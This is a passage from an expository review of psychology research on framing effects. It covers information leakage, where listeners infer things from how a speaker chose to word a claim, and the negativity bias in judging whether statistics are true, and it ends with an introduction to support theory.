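With these values, a complete sure option is no longer neutral. In the gain frame, its parts are worth +1 and −0.23, which average about +0.39. In the loss frame, they are worth −1 and +0.23, which average about −0.39. The complete gamble contains no "not" phrases and stays at 0 in both frames. The scores become −0.39 in the gain frame and +0.39 in the loss frame. Half the difference is 0.39, so the framing effect with complete descriptions should be about 39% as large as the standard one. The observed effect,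 measured in percentage points, was 42% as large.

DeKay chose the values to fit these data and had not specified this version in advance, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. The same values also accounted for the remaining effect in DeKay and Dou's two earlier samples, which is a fairer test, though those people answered the same four scenarios. The revised scores imply an equal effect in all nine matched comparisons, but the observed gaps ranged from 2 to 20 points. Some of that spread is chance, because most of the 18 pairs had only about 60 people each.

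In 2001, Mandel separated the verb ("saved" or "die") from whether the stated outcome was good or bad and found that neither affected people's choices, but both did in DeKay's much larger sample.

The verbs could matter for reasons other than tone. "Saved" suggests that the programme rescued people who would otherwise have died, while "will not die" doesn't particularly credit the programme with their survival. The verb could also set the reference point, as prospect theory assumes. DeKay's data don't distinguish between these possibilities.

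Using both "saved" and "die" in one description would remove the difference between the frames, but it would leave no second version for comparison. Druckman tried this in 2001 with a sure option in which 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. Kühberger takes the result as tentative evidence that people divide about evenly between the options when they see no frame. DeKay's results with complete descriptions suggest otherwise, since clear majorities chose the sure option in both frames.

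When a claim can be worded in two ways, somebody must choose between them. An official could announce that 400 people "will not be saved" or that 400 "will die". Both statements give the same number, but a listener may still wonder why the official chose one wording over the other.

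## Experiments on what a speaker's choice of frame reveals

Most experiments on what a speaker's wording reveals have used attribute framing, which is simpler because it concerns one thing and one number. A listener who wonders why an official said "will die" has to consider two programmes and several numbers.

### Ground beef, surgery and research teams

The standard example is Levin and Gaeth's 1988 experiment with ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". Leong's *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (2020) reports two later versions with students. The framing effect was about *d* = 0.39 for how lean they thought the beef was and 0.29 for how healthy.

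Levin and Gaeth attributed the label's weaker effect after tasting to averaging. Another possible explanation is that someone who has tasted the beef has less need to guess its fat content from the label.

In the 1982 lung cancer experiment by McNeil and colleagues, patients and physicians were likewise more willing to choose surgery after reading survival figures than after reading mortality figures. But they had read the results of both surgery and the alternative treatment, so they knew how the two compared. People in most attribute-framing experiments have to guess how the option described compares with the alternatives.

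In a 1989 experiment by Duchon and colleagues, which McKenzie and colleagues describe, participants played supervisors setting research budgets. Participants gave more money to a team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Claus and Walch's funding problem, which produced a framing effect even with exact numbers, is a version of this task.

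Psychologists have usually explained such effects by how people process the words. In *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*, Kreiner and Gamliel describe two such explanations, neither of which involves a speaker. One is that words like "success" bring up pleasant associations and words like "failure" unpleasant ones, which bias the rating. The other is that people concentrate on the figure they read and neglect its complement.

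### What the choice of words adds

Sher and McKenzie instead ask what a patient can learn from a doctor's choice to say "85% survive" rather than "15% die". They call what a listener can infer from such a choice "information leakage".

How much the choice of words is worth as evidence depends on how speakers choose. Let C be a background condition that matters to the listener, for example that the new treatment is better than the usual one. Suppose a doctor must use either frame A ("survive") or frame B ("die"), and is more likely to use A when C is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

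odds of C after hearing A = odds of C before × P(doctor says A if C is true) / P(doctor says A if C is false)

The fraction is greater than 1, so hearing A raises the odds of C. A doctor who does not say A says B, so each probability for B is 1 minus the corresponding probability for A. The fraction for B is therefore less than 1, so hearing B lowers the odds of C. The two statements are logically equivalent, but hearing them justifies different beliefs about C.

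Suppose half of all new treatments are better than the usual one, and doctors say "survive" 90% of the time when the treatment is better and 60% of the time when it is not. Out of 200 treatments, doctors will use "survive" for 90 of the 100 better ones and 60 of the 100 others. A patient who hears "survive" should put the chance that the treatment is better at 90 in 150, or 60%. Doctors will use "die" for 10 of the better treatments and 40 of the others, so a patient who hears "die" should put the chance at 10 in 50, or 20%. In this example, "die" changes the patient's estimate more than "survive" does because doctors say it less often.

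This can produce an ordinary framing effect. A patient might rate the treatment 8 out of 10 if it were better than the usual one and 4 if it were not. The average of these ratings, weighted by the chances, is 6.4 if the patient hears "survive" and 4.8 if the patient hears "die".

The gap should disappear if the doctor tosses a coin to choose the wording, or uses a form that allows only one wording. The patient is then equally likely to hear "survive" whether or not the treatment is better, so the chance stays at 50% and the rating at 6. The wording should also make no difference to a patient who already knows the usual survival rate.

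Bayes' rule does not supply the 90% and the 60%. To find out whether information leakage explains real framing effects, experimenters have to test whether speakers choose their words systematically and whether listeners react to what they infer from those words.

### How speakers choose

In 2006, Sher and McKenzie tested the reference point hypothesis, that speakers tend to mention a property when its level is above a reference point. This point is the usual, expected or initial level, such as the survival rate of the standard treatment. In prospect theory, the term instead refers to the outcome that separates gains from losses.

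McKenzie and Nelson had already found this tendency in 2003 using questionnaires. Participants were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had previously been full, and more likely to give a treatment's mortality rate if that rate was higher than the reference level.

Sher and McKenzie then used dice, for which neither description is good or bad. Some participants rolled a die with five black sides and one white side, and others rolled one with five white sides and one black side. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that some landed mostly on the rarer colour. After six rolls, participants described the result. Among those who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83% reported the number of blacks if their die had only one black side, compared with 36% if it had five.

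Suppose a listener knows that the rolls split evenly and thinks the two dice are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, these percentages imply that the listener should put the chance that the die has only one black side at about 70% if the speaker mentions black and about 21% if the speaker mentions white.

A speaker's opinion can also affect the wording. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a description of the research team in Duchon's problem. Half read that the team was extremely impressive, that its members were leaders in their fields, and that even its failures were valiant. The rest read that the team was utterly incompetent. Both teams had the same success rate, but the impressive team took on harder projects, so there was no obvious level of success to expect from either. Participants then reported on the team to a supervisor by completing sentences, one of which required either the success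 rate or the failure rate. They were much more likely to give the success rate if they had read about the impressive team.

Sher and McKenzie conclude that a positive frame can serve as an implicit recommendation. They suggest that speakers mention whatever stands out to them, and that being unusually common is only one reason for something to stand out. For example, people might quote a football team's wins if the wins were dramatic and the losses forgettable. They admit that this broader hypothesis is vague, because they have no general theory of what makes something stand out. The two research teams were extreme cases, and speakers may reveal much less when comparing a good team with a slightly better one.

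### What listeners infer

McKenzie and Nelson's experiment with Mary's glass tested what listeners infer from a speaker's wording. Most listeners who heard "half empty" inferred that the glass had been full, while those who heard "half full" were evenly split. This asymmetry makes sense if people normally describe containers by how full they are, because "half empty" would then be the more unusual description. McKenzie and Nelson found the same tendency for glasses that were a quarter or three quarters full.

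The researchers also asked participants about a new medical treatment under which half of patients survived. Participants who read about its 50% survival rate were more likely than those who read about its 50% mortality rate to think that fewer patients had survived under the old treatment. The treatment scenario depends on readers making this inference.

A questionnaire that asks what a glass contained earlier may prompt people to look for clues they would otherwise ignore. Sher and McKenzie therefore watched what people did with real cups. Each participant sat in front of a full cup of water and an empty one. Supposedly as a warm-up, the experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other and place "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" in a marked square. Both cups then held the same amount, so either fit the request. Participants were more likely to choose the originally full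 cup if the experimenter had asked for a half-empty one. Variations with quarters and three quarters gave the same result, and follow-up questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose.

The pouring experiments are good evidence that people make these inferences without deliberately working them out. But the participants were not rating the cups, so the results do not show that such inferences cause people to prefer beef described as lean or teams described by their successes.

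### From inferences to ratings

Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, looked for that causal link. They described a basketball player who "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots last season, and one group rated his value to a team. As usual, people rated him more highly when they read about the shots he made.

A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. People who read "made" tended to give lower estimates of how many shots a typical player makes than people who read "missed". The researchers then gave each estimate to somebody in a third group as background information. Everyone in the third group read the same complete description of the player, which said that he had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, but they rated him more highly if the estimate they received came from somebody who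 had read "made". The difference was similar to the one in the first group.

This shows that the inferences people draw from a frame are large enough to produce a framing effect, but not that they normally do so. The third group received an explicit estimate, whereas people who read only "made 40%" may never think about the typical player unless somebody asks.

In a second experiment, the framing effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, who presumably had less need to guess what a good shooting percentage is. Participants also rated the treatment with 85% survivors, and there the effect was equally strong at every level of basketball knowledge, so the experts were not generally resistant to framing. But averaging could also explain this if knowing the game dilutes the effect of a description, as tasting dilutes the effect of a label.

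Telling people the missing background fact is a more direct test, because it leaves nothing to infer. McKenzie and Mikkelsen came close to this in a 2000 experiment on judgements of evidence, which Sher and McKenzie describe. Participants imagined studying whether genes are related to personality in a population where everyone has genotype A or B and personality X or Y. Some tested the hypothesis that people with personality Y have genotype B, and others tested the hypothesis that people with genotype A have personality X. The two hypotheses are logically equivalent because both rule out only the combination of A and Y.

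Participants then learned of one person with A and X and another with B and Y, and said which person supported the hypothesis more strongly. Most chose the person whose characteristics the hypothesis mentioned, so the wording changed how they judged the evidence. This is reasonable if people usually phrase hypotheses in terms of rare events, as other experiments suggest they do. A person is unlikely to have both a rare gene and a rare trait if the two are unrelated, but most people will have neither whether or not the two are related.

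When the hypotheses concerned familiar matters such as psychosis and HIV, and the experimenters reminded participants which events were rare, the framing effect almost disappeared. Participants then tended to choose the rare combination whether or not the hypothesis mentioned it. This result fits the information leakage explanation well, though the task was to weigh evidence rather than rate a product or a treatment.

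Differences between people provide further evidence. Holmes and colleagues gave 597 American adults a report on research that had found girls and boys equally good at maths. Half read sentences that compared girls with boys ("girls do just as well as boys"), and the rest read sentences that compared boys with girls. Participants then said which group was naturally more skilled and picked out the part of the report that had influenced them most.

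Most people (71%) cited one of the sentences that compared girls and boys. Among them, 51% chose boys when boys were the standard of comparison, and 29% did when girls were. The effect was larger among those who did not cite these sentences: 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, and 35% did when girls were.

Holmes and colleagues tested how well people understood what such sentences imply, using two invented groups, the Balurians and the Arigans. In some questions, participants had to predict how a journalist who privately believed one group was better would word a finding that the two were equal. In others, they had to infer a journalist's belief from the wording. People who scored higher were more likely to accept the implication in the maths report, and test scores predicted this better than measures of reflective thinking or of understanding other people's minds.

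The same relationship held in a second experiment about groups with no reputation for maths, such as Montanans and Wyomingites. In that experiment, the effect was no weaker among people who cited the sentences than among the others. Holmes and colleagues suggest that in the first experiment, some people noticed the implication about boys and rejected it because it matched a stereotype. A listener can apparently infer what a speaker believes without adopting the belief. But the evidence is correlational, and people who do well on the test may differ in other ways Holmes and colleagues did not measure.

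### When the speaker had no choice

If framing effects come from inferences about the speaker's choice, they should shrink when people know that the speaker had no real choice. Leong tested this with the basketball problem. Half of 439 students read that a fellow recruiter had chosen how to describe the player. The other half read that a computer had chosen the description at random, which is how most framing experiments assign descriptions. The framing effect was about the same in both groups.

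In the two beef experiments, a friend in a supermarket described a package of beef with a torn label. In some cases the friend repeated the only description left on the label, which involved little choice. In others the friend used the description that had been torn off. Saying "85% lean" when the label shows only "15% fat" takes some effort, so it should reveal more about the friend's view of the beef.

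| What students rated | What varied besides the frame | Students | Framing effect (*d*) | Test for a change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's value | A recruiter or a random computer chose the wording | 439 | 0.47 | p = 0.50 |
| Leanness of the beef | The tear left the description readable or removed the unused one | 436 | 0.39 | p = 0.42 |
| Healthiness of the beef | The tear removed the unused description or the one the friend gave | 381 | 0.29 | p = 0.78 |

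None of the changes detectably influenced the framing effect. The basketball experiment had about 110 people in each condition, so it had a good chance of detecting whether the effect had disappeared completely, but little chance of detecting whether it had fallen by a third. The beef experiments were less sensitive because their framing effects were smaller to begin with.

Leong suggests that the inferences are fast and largely unconscious, so explicit knowledge about the speaker does not affect them. Sher and McKenzie had anticipated this in 2006 with a comparison to facial expressions. Even if Bob knows that a nervous disorder causes the slight upward curl of Sue's mouth, she may still look happy to him.

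This explanation is plausible, but it weakens both the evidence for the account and the defence of people's rationality. The theory that "made" has pleasanter associations than "missed" predicts the same result when a computer chooses the wording at random, without assuming any unconscious inference. Students who believed the choice was random had no reason to rate the player differently. At best, they were misapplying a habit that works in conversation.

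Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, had slightly more success. They ran six experiments with 1,211 people in all, using pairs such as a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose a frame sometimes weakened the framing effect, particularly in within-subjects designs. Comparing several versions probably helps participants notice the limit, though it may also help them guess what the experimenters expect.

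### When the speaker is an opponent

People respond more clearly to a speaker's motives. Leong paired 146 students as speakers and listeners for a 32-round game about cups of water. In each round, the speaker saw a target cup and a hidden cup, and described the target by how full or how empty it was. The listener saw only this description and guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the hidden cup. In the first 16 rounds, both players earned a point for a correct guess. In the last 16, the speaker earned a point for a wrong one.

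| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker used "full" when the hidden cup was emptier | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker used "full" when the hidden cup was fuller | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after reading "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after reading "empty" | 33% | 50% |

When speakers and listeners had shared interests, speakers chose frames as the reference point hypothesis predicts, and listeners guessed correctly 78% of the time. When their interests were opposed, the speakers' wording no longer depended on the hidden cup, and listeners stopped relying on it. Listeners then guessed correctly 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

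The listeners adapted well, but the game differs from an ordinary framing experiment. They guessed a fact instead of rating anything, and they found out after each round whether they were right, so they could learn that the wording had become useless. Every pair also played the cooperative rounds first, so the effect of the new incentives is hard to separate from that of practice or fatigue.

The wording of the question mattered too. Leong ran the cooperative game again with 49 pairs, but asked whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier than the target. Pairs now followed the reference point hypothesis in 40% of rounds and did the opposite in another 40%. Some listeners in the original game may therefore have matched "full" with "fuller" without considering why the speaker chose the word.

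The experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues measured preferences, so they are closer to ordinary framing. Making the relationship between speaker and listener competitive instead of collaborative consistently reduced the framing effect, in both between-subjects and within-subjects designs. The word "winning" should have the same pleasant associations whoever says it, so associations alone do not easily explain the reduction, though they could explain the part of the effect that remained. People facing an opponent may also have doubted the figures themselves.

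Default options, which take effect unless a person chooses something else, show a similar pattern. Leong cites a 2020 experiment by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which people accepted another player's default 90% of the time when the two players' interests were aligned and 58% when they were not.

If a shop prints "75% lean" on all its beef, regardless of how lean it is compared with other beef, shoppers can't infer anything from the choice of words. If they understand this, the label should influence them less than the same words from a friend. Leong proposes comparing the influence of wording chosen by marketers and politicians with that of wording chosen by friends.

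### Two programmes in the same frame

Information leakage is harder to apply to the disease problem. A doctor who says "85% survive" is describing one treatment, so the wording can suggest that this treatment is relatively good. In the disease problem, the speaker describes both programmes in terms of lives saved, or both in terms of deaths, so any good news implied by "saved" might apply equally to both. The lung cancer experiment raises the same difficulty, because McNeil and colleagues reworded the results of surgery and radiation together.

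To explain the effect, researchers would need to show that speakers tend to describe both programmes in terms of lives saved when conditions favour the sure option, and that listeners choose the sure option because they infer those conditions. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown this.

By 2008, Sher and McKenzie had run a preliminary experiment in which they gave participants complete descriptions of the two programmes and asked some of them to persuade a listener to choose one. Participants had to describe both programmes in terms of either "saved" or "die", and they were more likely to use "saved" when arguing for the sure option. This suggests that speakers can anticipate the framing effect, but people told to persuade somebody may choose their words more strategically than they would in conversation.

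In another experiment, participants said which programme they preferred and then described both to a committee that would choose between them, wording each description as they liked. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described that option by the number of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If the committee initially thought both preferences equally likely, it should put the chance that a speaker prefers the sure option at about 63% when the speaker describes that option with "saved" and 27% when the speaker uses "die".

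Participants tended to word the gamble's good outcome as 600 people saved and its bad outcome as 600 people dying, whichever programme they preferred. The standard problem never mixes the two words like this, so the experiment does not show what a speaker reveals by using one frame throughout. It also did not test how listeners react. Sher and McKenzie answered "we do not know" when asked whether information leakage is important in such problems.

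Even if listeners could tell which programme a speaker preferred, they would have less reason to follow that preference than in the treatment scenario, where they can infer something about a missing fact, the usual survival rate, from the wording. DeKay's complete descriptions give every outcome and its probability, so listeners could learn little from the wording except the speaker's opinion. That opinion would deserve some weight if the speaker were an expert who knew more about the disease than the description included.

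## Experiments on judging whether a claim is true or probable

People who choose differently under two wordings can often justify this by what they care about. They may mind a loss more than a missed gain, or want to follow the preference of an expert who chose the words. People can't justify a difference in their beliefs this way. For example, the number of marriages that end in divorce doesn't depend on what the person estimating it wants, so the estimate shouldn't either.

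In probability theory, logically equivalent statements must have the same probability, and the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. A person who thinks it 70% likely that more than a quarter of species face extinction must also think it 70% likely that fewer than three quarters are safe, and 30% likely that at least three quarters are. Beliefs that follow these rules are coherent, but they may still be badly mistaken, because coherence concerns only how a person's beliefs fit together.

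Belief is therefore a stricter test of description invariance than choice, but wording can still reasonably affect belief through information leakage, because a speaker's choice of words can indicate how far to trust the statement. If careless or dishonest speakers favour one wording, listeners have reason to believe it less. Experiments on belief have to establish whether the wording changes what people accept as true, and whether it does so by changing what they think of the source.

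### Bad news and belief

The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig reported the first experiments of this kind in *Sad, thus true* (2009). He used two online surveys and a paper questionnaire, according to Pacific Standard's *Sad But True*. Participants read statistics worded positively or negatively and rated how true they were on a four-point scale. For example, half of the participants in one experiment read that 80% of German marriages last ten years or longer, and the other half read that 20% of couples divorce within ten years. Another statistic was that the police had solved 70% of rape cases or, in the negative wording, had not solved 30%.

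People rated the negative versions as truer in all three experiments (*d* between 0.60 and 0.82), an effect at least as large as that of the disease problem in Many Labs. Psychologists call this tendency the negativity bias in truth judgements.

The two statements about marriage are not quite equivalent, because a marriage that ends in the sixth year when one partner dies has neither lasted ten years nor ended in divorce. Few marriages end this way so early, so this difference probably explains little of the effect. The statements about solved and unsolved crimes are closer to equivalent.

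Hilbig considered two explanations. People may think harder about negative information, and more thought can make a message more persuasive. Alternatively, evidence for a negative statement may come to mind more easily, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Judgements should take longer under the first explanation and less time under the second. In 2012, Hilbig measured response times in two experiments and varied the delay between reading and judging in a third, and the results favoured the second explanation.

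Hilbig also used a statistical model to separate what people know from how readily they answer "true" when they don't know. According to Jaffé and Greifeneder's *Less Than I Expected and oh so True?*, the model suggested that wording affects only how readily people answer "true" when they don't know. This makes sense for statistics that few people have looked up. The wording influences guesses, but the experiments don't show that it would change the answer of somebody who knew the divorce rate.

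Ease of processing might also explain an effect that doesn't depend on good or bad news. Vera Hoorens and Susanne Bruckmüller found in 2015 that people agreed more with statements comparing what men and women do when the statements said "more than" instead of "less than". Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 4.08 for "more than" and 3.56 for "less than". Later experiments found the effect with some sets of statements but not others. Where it appeared, people also read the "more than" versions faster.

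### Failures and reversals

Mariela Jaffé and Rainer Greifeneder, psychologists at the University of Basel, tried to use the negativity bias in a study of women's health and well-being. They wrote eight true statements about women in German-speaking countries, each in a positive and a negative wording, such as "30% of German-speaking women text while driving a car" and "70% of German-speaking women do not text while driving a car". Each of 182 students judged all eight statements in one wording or the other. They accepted 56% of the positive statements and 50% of the negative ones, a small but statistically significant effect opposite to the negativity bias (*d* = 0.33).

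Looking for a reason, Jaffé and Greifeneder noticed that some of Hilbig's negative statistics were better than they had expected. One was that 20% of German marriages end within ten years, and they had expected a higher figure. Jaffé and Greifeneder therefore asked 81 other students to guess the percentages in the pair's own eight statements. The students overestimated the bad outcome in only three of them.

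In the next experiment, they kept the sentences but lowered the negative percentages to about 13.5 percentage points below what students expected. Students thought about 23% of women die of cardiovascular disease, so the new negative statement was that 10% die of it, and the positive version was that 90% do not. The negativity bias now appeared, with the 114 participants accepting 55% of the negative statements and 43% of the positive ones (*d* = 0.61).

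A final experiment with 234 people used figures set above or below expectations separately for each wording. People accepted 57% of negative statements when the figure was lower than expected and 45% when it was higher. They accepted positive statements at about the same rate in both cases (54% and 55%).

Jaffé and Greifeneder suggest that people like to believe good news, including a low figure for something bad. If so, people's wishes influence their beliefs, which is not supposed to happen if their beliefs are coherent. The results only partly fit this explanation, because a higher figure than expected for something good is also good news, but it did not make people more likely to believe the positive statements.

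Another explanation is that people may read "10%" as "at least 10%". Somebody who believes that 23% of women die of cardiovascular disease can then accept "10% die of it" as true, but has to reject "90% do not die of it" because they believe that only 77% do not. This reading predicts a negativity bias whenever the bad outcome is rarer than people think, and the opposite bias whenever it is more common, which matches both the reversal in the first experiment and the bias in the adjusted one. It would also make the difference in answers reasonable, because "at least 10% die" and "at least 90% do not die" are different claims.

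This explanation has the same weakness as the good-news explanation, because in the final experiment low figures should also have made the positive statements easier to accept. Jaffé and Greifeneder did not ask participants how they understood the percentages. Adding "exactly" to the statements, as experimenters have done with the disease problem, would be a simple test.

The size of the numbers matters in *Negative Is True Here and Now*, which reports more experiments by the same psychologists. They started from the theory that people think more abstractly about distant things and give more weight to their good side. If so, the negativity bias should be weaker for statements about faraway countries.

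In the first experiment, 58 German speakers judged 20 statements adapted from Hilbig and showed the usual negativity bias, accepting 56% of negative statements and 44% of positive ones. The gap was not detectably smaller for distant countries, and four of the ten statements about Germany showed no bias. The psychologists then kept five statements about Germany that had shown the bias and five about distant countries that had not, and tested them on 81 new people. The bias appeared for Germany (55% against 33%) and tended to reverse for the distant countries (45% against 57%). This is weak evidence for the theory, because the psychologists had chosen the statements for showing this pattern.

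The third experiment, whose plan was fixed in advance with a journal, used 56 statistics that were about equally true of Germany and Ireland. Each of the 134 participants, all in Germany, read about one of the two countries and saw 28 statements worded negatively and 28 worded positively. On average, they accepted 17.1 of the negative statements and 17.4 of the positive ones, so there was no overall negativity bias.

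Distance made a small difference. People accepted 65% of negative and 62% of positive statements about Germany, compared with 58% and 62% of those about Ireland. The gap between negative and positive statements differed significantly between the two countries (p = 0.028), but the gap for Germany was not itself significant. When the analysis allowed for differences between individual statements, neither country's gap was significant by itself.

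The third experiment differed from the earlier ones in the range of its percentages. In the second experiment, the negative version had the smaller number in nine of the ten statements, as in "20% divorce". For the third, the psychologists chose statements whose negative percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the bias arises because people are more willing to accept small percentages, perhaps because they read them as minimums, balancing the numbers should remove it, and it did. But the statements were also new, so the balanced numbers may not be why the bias disappeared.

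### "Unsatisfied" and "not satisfied"

A statement can be negative because it uses a word for something bad, such as "unsatisfied", or because it negates a word for something good, as in "not satisfied". Hilbig's statements included both kinds. "20% divorce" names a bad outcome, and "30% of the population are not reached by vaccination measures" negates a good one.

*Negative or Negated, Thus True?* reports five experiments in which Jaffé and Greifeneder separated the effects of negativity and negation. Both seemed to contribute to the negativity bias, but negation had the more stable effect. In *Negated and thus true?*, Kern (2022) illustrates the wordings they compared with the claim "39 percent of German women are satisfied with their appearance", which can become "61 percent are unsatisfied" or "61 percent are not satisfied". People were especially likely to believe the "not satisfied"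 version.

Jaffé thinks this is because there are more ways of not being satisfied than of being satisfied. In further experiments, participants read about people who were satisfied to different degrees and chose the statement that fit each person. They tended to choose "not satisfied" for people who were partly or sometimes satisfied. A reader who thinks of all these cases may easily believe that they add up to 61%.

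People may well reach their answers this way, but the answers are still incoherent. If "not satisfied" covers all the doubtful cases, "satisfied" covers only the clear ones, so "39% satisfied" should seem just as believable as "61% not satisfied". "Unsatisfied" is different, because a woman with no particular feelings about her appearance might be neither satisfied nor unsatisfied. "Not satisfied" is therefore the stricter logical opposite of "satisfied", and it had the more reliable effect.

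Negation may also have contributed to the reversal in the study of women's health, where the positive version said women "do not text" while driving or "do not die" of cardiovascular disease. But the same sentences produced a negativity bias when the percentages changed, so negation cannot have been the only influence.

### Political statistics

In *Optimisten glaubt man nicht* (German for "nobody believes optimists"), the communication researchers Koch, Peter and Obermaier (2013) tested whether the bias also applies to what politicians say. They had 204 students from southern Germany rate eight statistics about health in distant Hamburg. One statistic was that 55% of residents over 65 have no chronic health problems or, in the other wording, that 45% do. The researchers warned the students that some statements were accurate, some distorted and some false.

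On a five-point scale of accuracy, the negative statements averaged 3.36 and the positive ones 2.84. This is a large difference, about one standard deviation of students' average scores. The researchers had also balanced the statements so that neither wording always described the majority. Small percentages therefore cannot explain all of the negativity bias, though they may have affected the study of Germany and Ireland.

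Six of the eight statements showed the expected difference, five of them significantly. A statement about drug use showed a negativity bias when students saw a mixture of positive and negative statements (3.58 against 2.75), but a strong reversal when their statements were all positive or all negative (2.61 against 3.77). The researchers treated this as a coincidence, since no other statement showed this pattern.

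In the second experiment, 980 people read an invented newspaper interview with a health spokesman in Hamburg's parliament, who quoted eight statistics. Readers rated the statistics' credibility at 3.51 out of 5 when all eight were worded negatively and 3.10 when all eight were worded positively (*d* ≈ 0.47). Ratings for interviews with mixed wordings fell in between. Readers also found the spokesman more trustworthy when he used negative wordings (3.65 against 3.33), but not more competent.

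This experiment is closer to real political communication, but the researchers had replaced the two statements that did not show the expected effect in the first experiment. The result is therefore better evidence of whether the bias persists in an article than of how common it is among political statistics in general.

### Wording or source

People could be justified in believing negative statements more if they infer something about the speaker from the wording. Suppose that half of the statistics people hear are accurate, and that speakers use the negative wording for 50% of accurate statistics but only 30% of inaccurate ones, because speakers with inaccurate figures are more often trying to sell something. Out of 200 statistics, people will then hear 80 in the negative wording and 120 in the positive wording, with 50 accurate ones in each group. They should put the chance of accuracy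 at about 63% for a negative statistic and 42% for a positive one.

People associate positive and negative wordings with different sources. *Trusting the Facts* (Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2017 study in which Koch and Peter asked participants to guess where statistics came from. Participants tended to attribute positive statements to political speeches and negative ones to news reports. Koch and Peter argue that people have learned this from the media, where news is mostly bad and advertising mostly cheerful, so a positive statistic makes them suspect an attempt at persuasion.

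Readers of the positive version of the interview with the Hamburg spokesman were slightly more likely to suspect that he wanted to persuade them. Those who suspected this felt more pressured, and those who felt pressured believed the statistics less. Koch and colleagues estimated the effect of this whole chain by multiplying the strengths of its three links (0.11, 0.38 and −0.43), which gives about −0.02. The wording's remaining effect was −0.14, so suspicion of the speaker accounts for only about an eighth of the total.

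Even that figure depends on assumptions, because the experiment assigned the wordings at random but not the suspicion or the feeling of pressure. Someone who disbelieved the statistics for another reason might have concluded afterwards that the spokesman was trying to manipulate them. The spokesman in the interview wasn't arguing for any policy, so the share could be larger for a speaker who is openly campaigning.

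Lindgren and colleagues tested the connection with news directly. They gave members of a Swedish survey panel 15 true statistics about climate change, vaccination and immigration. Each participant saw a random mixture of negative and positive wordings, such as the share of the world's species that are threatened with extinction (about 25%) or the share that are not (about 75%). Half of the participants also read that the statements came from the news media. If negative wording works as a hint that a statistic comes from the news, it should matter much less to people who already know the source.

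The analysis covered 39,811 ratings from 2,726 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative statements scored 0.10 higher than positive ones, or about 0.6 points on the original seven-point scale. The difference was 0.11 when people had no information about the source and 0.10 when they knew it was the news media. This drop was tiny, but statistically significant because the sample was so large.

People who trusted the news media did not respond more to the information about the source either. They showed a slightly smaller negativity bias than people who distrusted the media, though a larger one would be more natural if the bias came from trust in news. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for opinions and background.

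These results count against the idea that people believe bad news mainly because it sounds like journalism. They are not conclusive, because "the news media" is a vague label and participants may have paid it little attention. Participants who saw no source may also have assumed that researchers at a university had checked the figures. But in both this experiment and the one with the spokesman, participants' views of the source explained only a small part of the effect.

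Prior opinions mattered much more. Lindgren and colleagues had asked participants about the three issues beforehand, and used the answers to estimate how well each wording fitted their opinions. The gap was 0.19 for people whose opinions strongly favoured the negative wording, such as opponents of vaccination who read about a vaccine's failures, and 0.02 for people at the other end of the scale.

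People's opinions can reasonably affect whether they believe a statistic. Someone who distrusts vaccines may doubt an official figure for how often a vaccine works, but they should equally doubt the figure for how often it fails, since subtracting either from 100% gives the other. The source doesn't explain why people treated the two figures differently.

The results might be explained by people reading the figures as minimums. Someone who thinks that 40% of species are under threat can accept that 25% are, meaning "25% or more", but must deny that 75% are safe, because they think only 60% are. The word "about" in the statement loosens this reading but doesn't rule it out. Mandel and Kelly found that many people took "half" to mean roughly half and probably more. On this account, opinions matter because they determine which of the two minimums a person thinks is met. Lindgren and colleagues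 did not ask participants how they read the numbers, so their work does not test this explanation.

The table sets out the main results on truth judgements. A dash means that the source gives only the difference between the wordings.

| Experiment | People | Negative wording | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbig, 2009 | – | – | *d* of 0.60 to 0.82 in favour of negative |
| Koch and colleagues, single statements | 204 | 3.36 out of 5 | 2.84 out of 5 |
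| Koch and colleagues, interview | 980 | 3.51 out of 5 | 3.10 out of 5 |
| Jaffé and Greifeneder, original figures | 182 | 50% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Jaffé and Greifeneder, lowered figures | 114 | 55% accepted | 43% accepted |
| *Negative Is True Here and Now*, Germany | 67 | 65% accepted | 62% accepted |
| *Negative Is True Here and Now*, Ireland | 67 | 58% accepted | 62% accepted |
| Lindgren and colleagues | 2,726 | – | 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 |

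The bias is common, but it is less dependable than the framing effect in the disease problem. Its direction depends on the statements used, and few experiments have used more than 20. Adding participants doesn't make up for having so few statements. Nearly 40,000 ratings give a precise estimate for Lindgren and colleagues' 15 statistics, but a different 15 might produce a different result.

### Support theory

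Rating a statement as true or false shows only roughly how likely a person thinks it is. Other experimenters ask people for probabilities, which lets them check by arithmetic whether the answers follow the rules of coherence. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed the best-known account of the results, support theory, in 1994.

In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, written *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. When somebody judges whether description A is true rather than description B, the judged probability is

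P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If the support for A is 6 and the support for B is 4, the person gives A a probability of 60%. The formula is compatible with ordinary probability theory, except that two descriptions of the same event may have different support. Tversky and Koehler assumed that unpacking a description, which means listing some of the possibilities it covers, usually increases its support. The list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more prominent.

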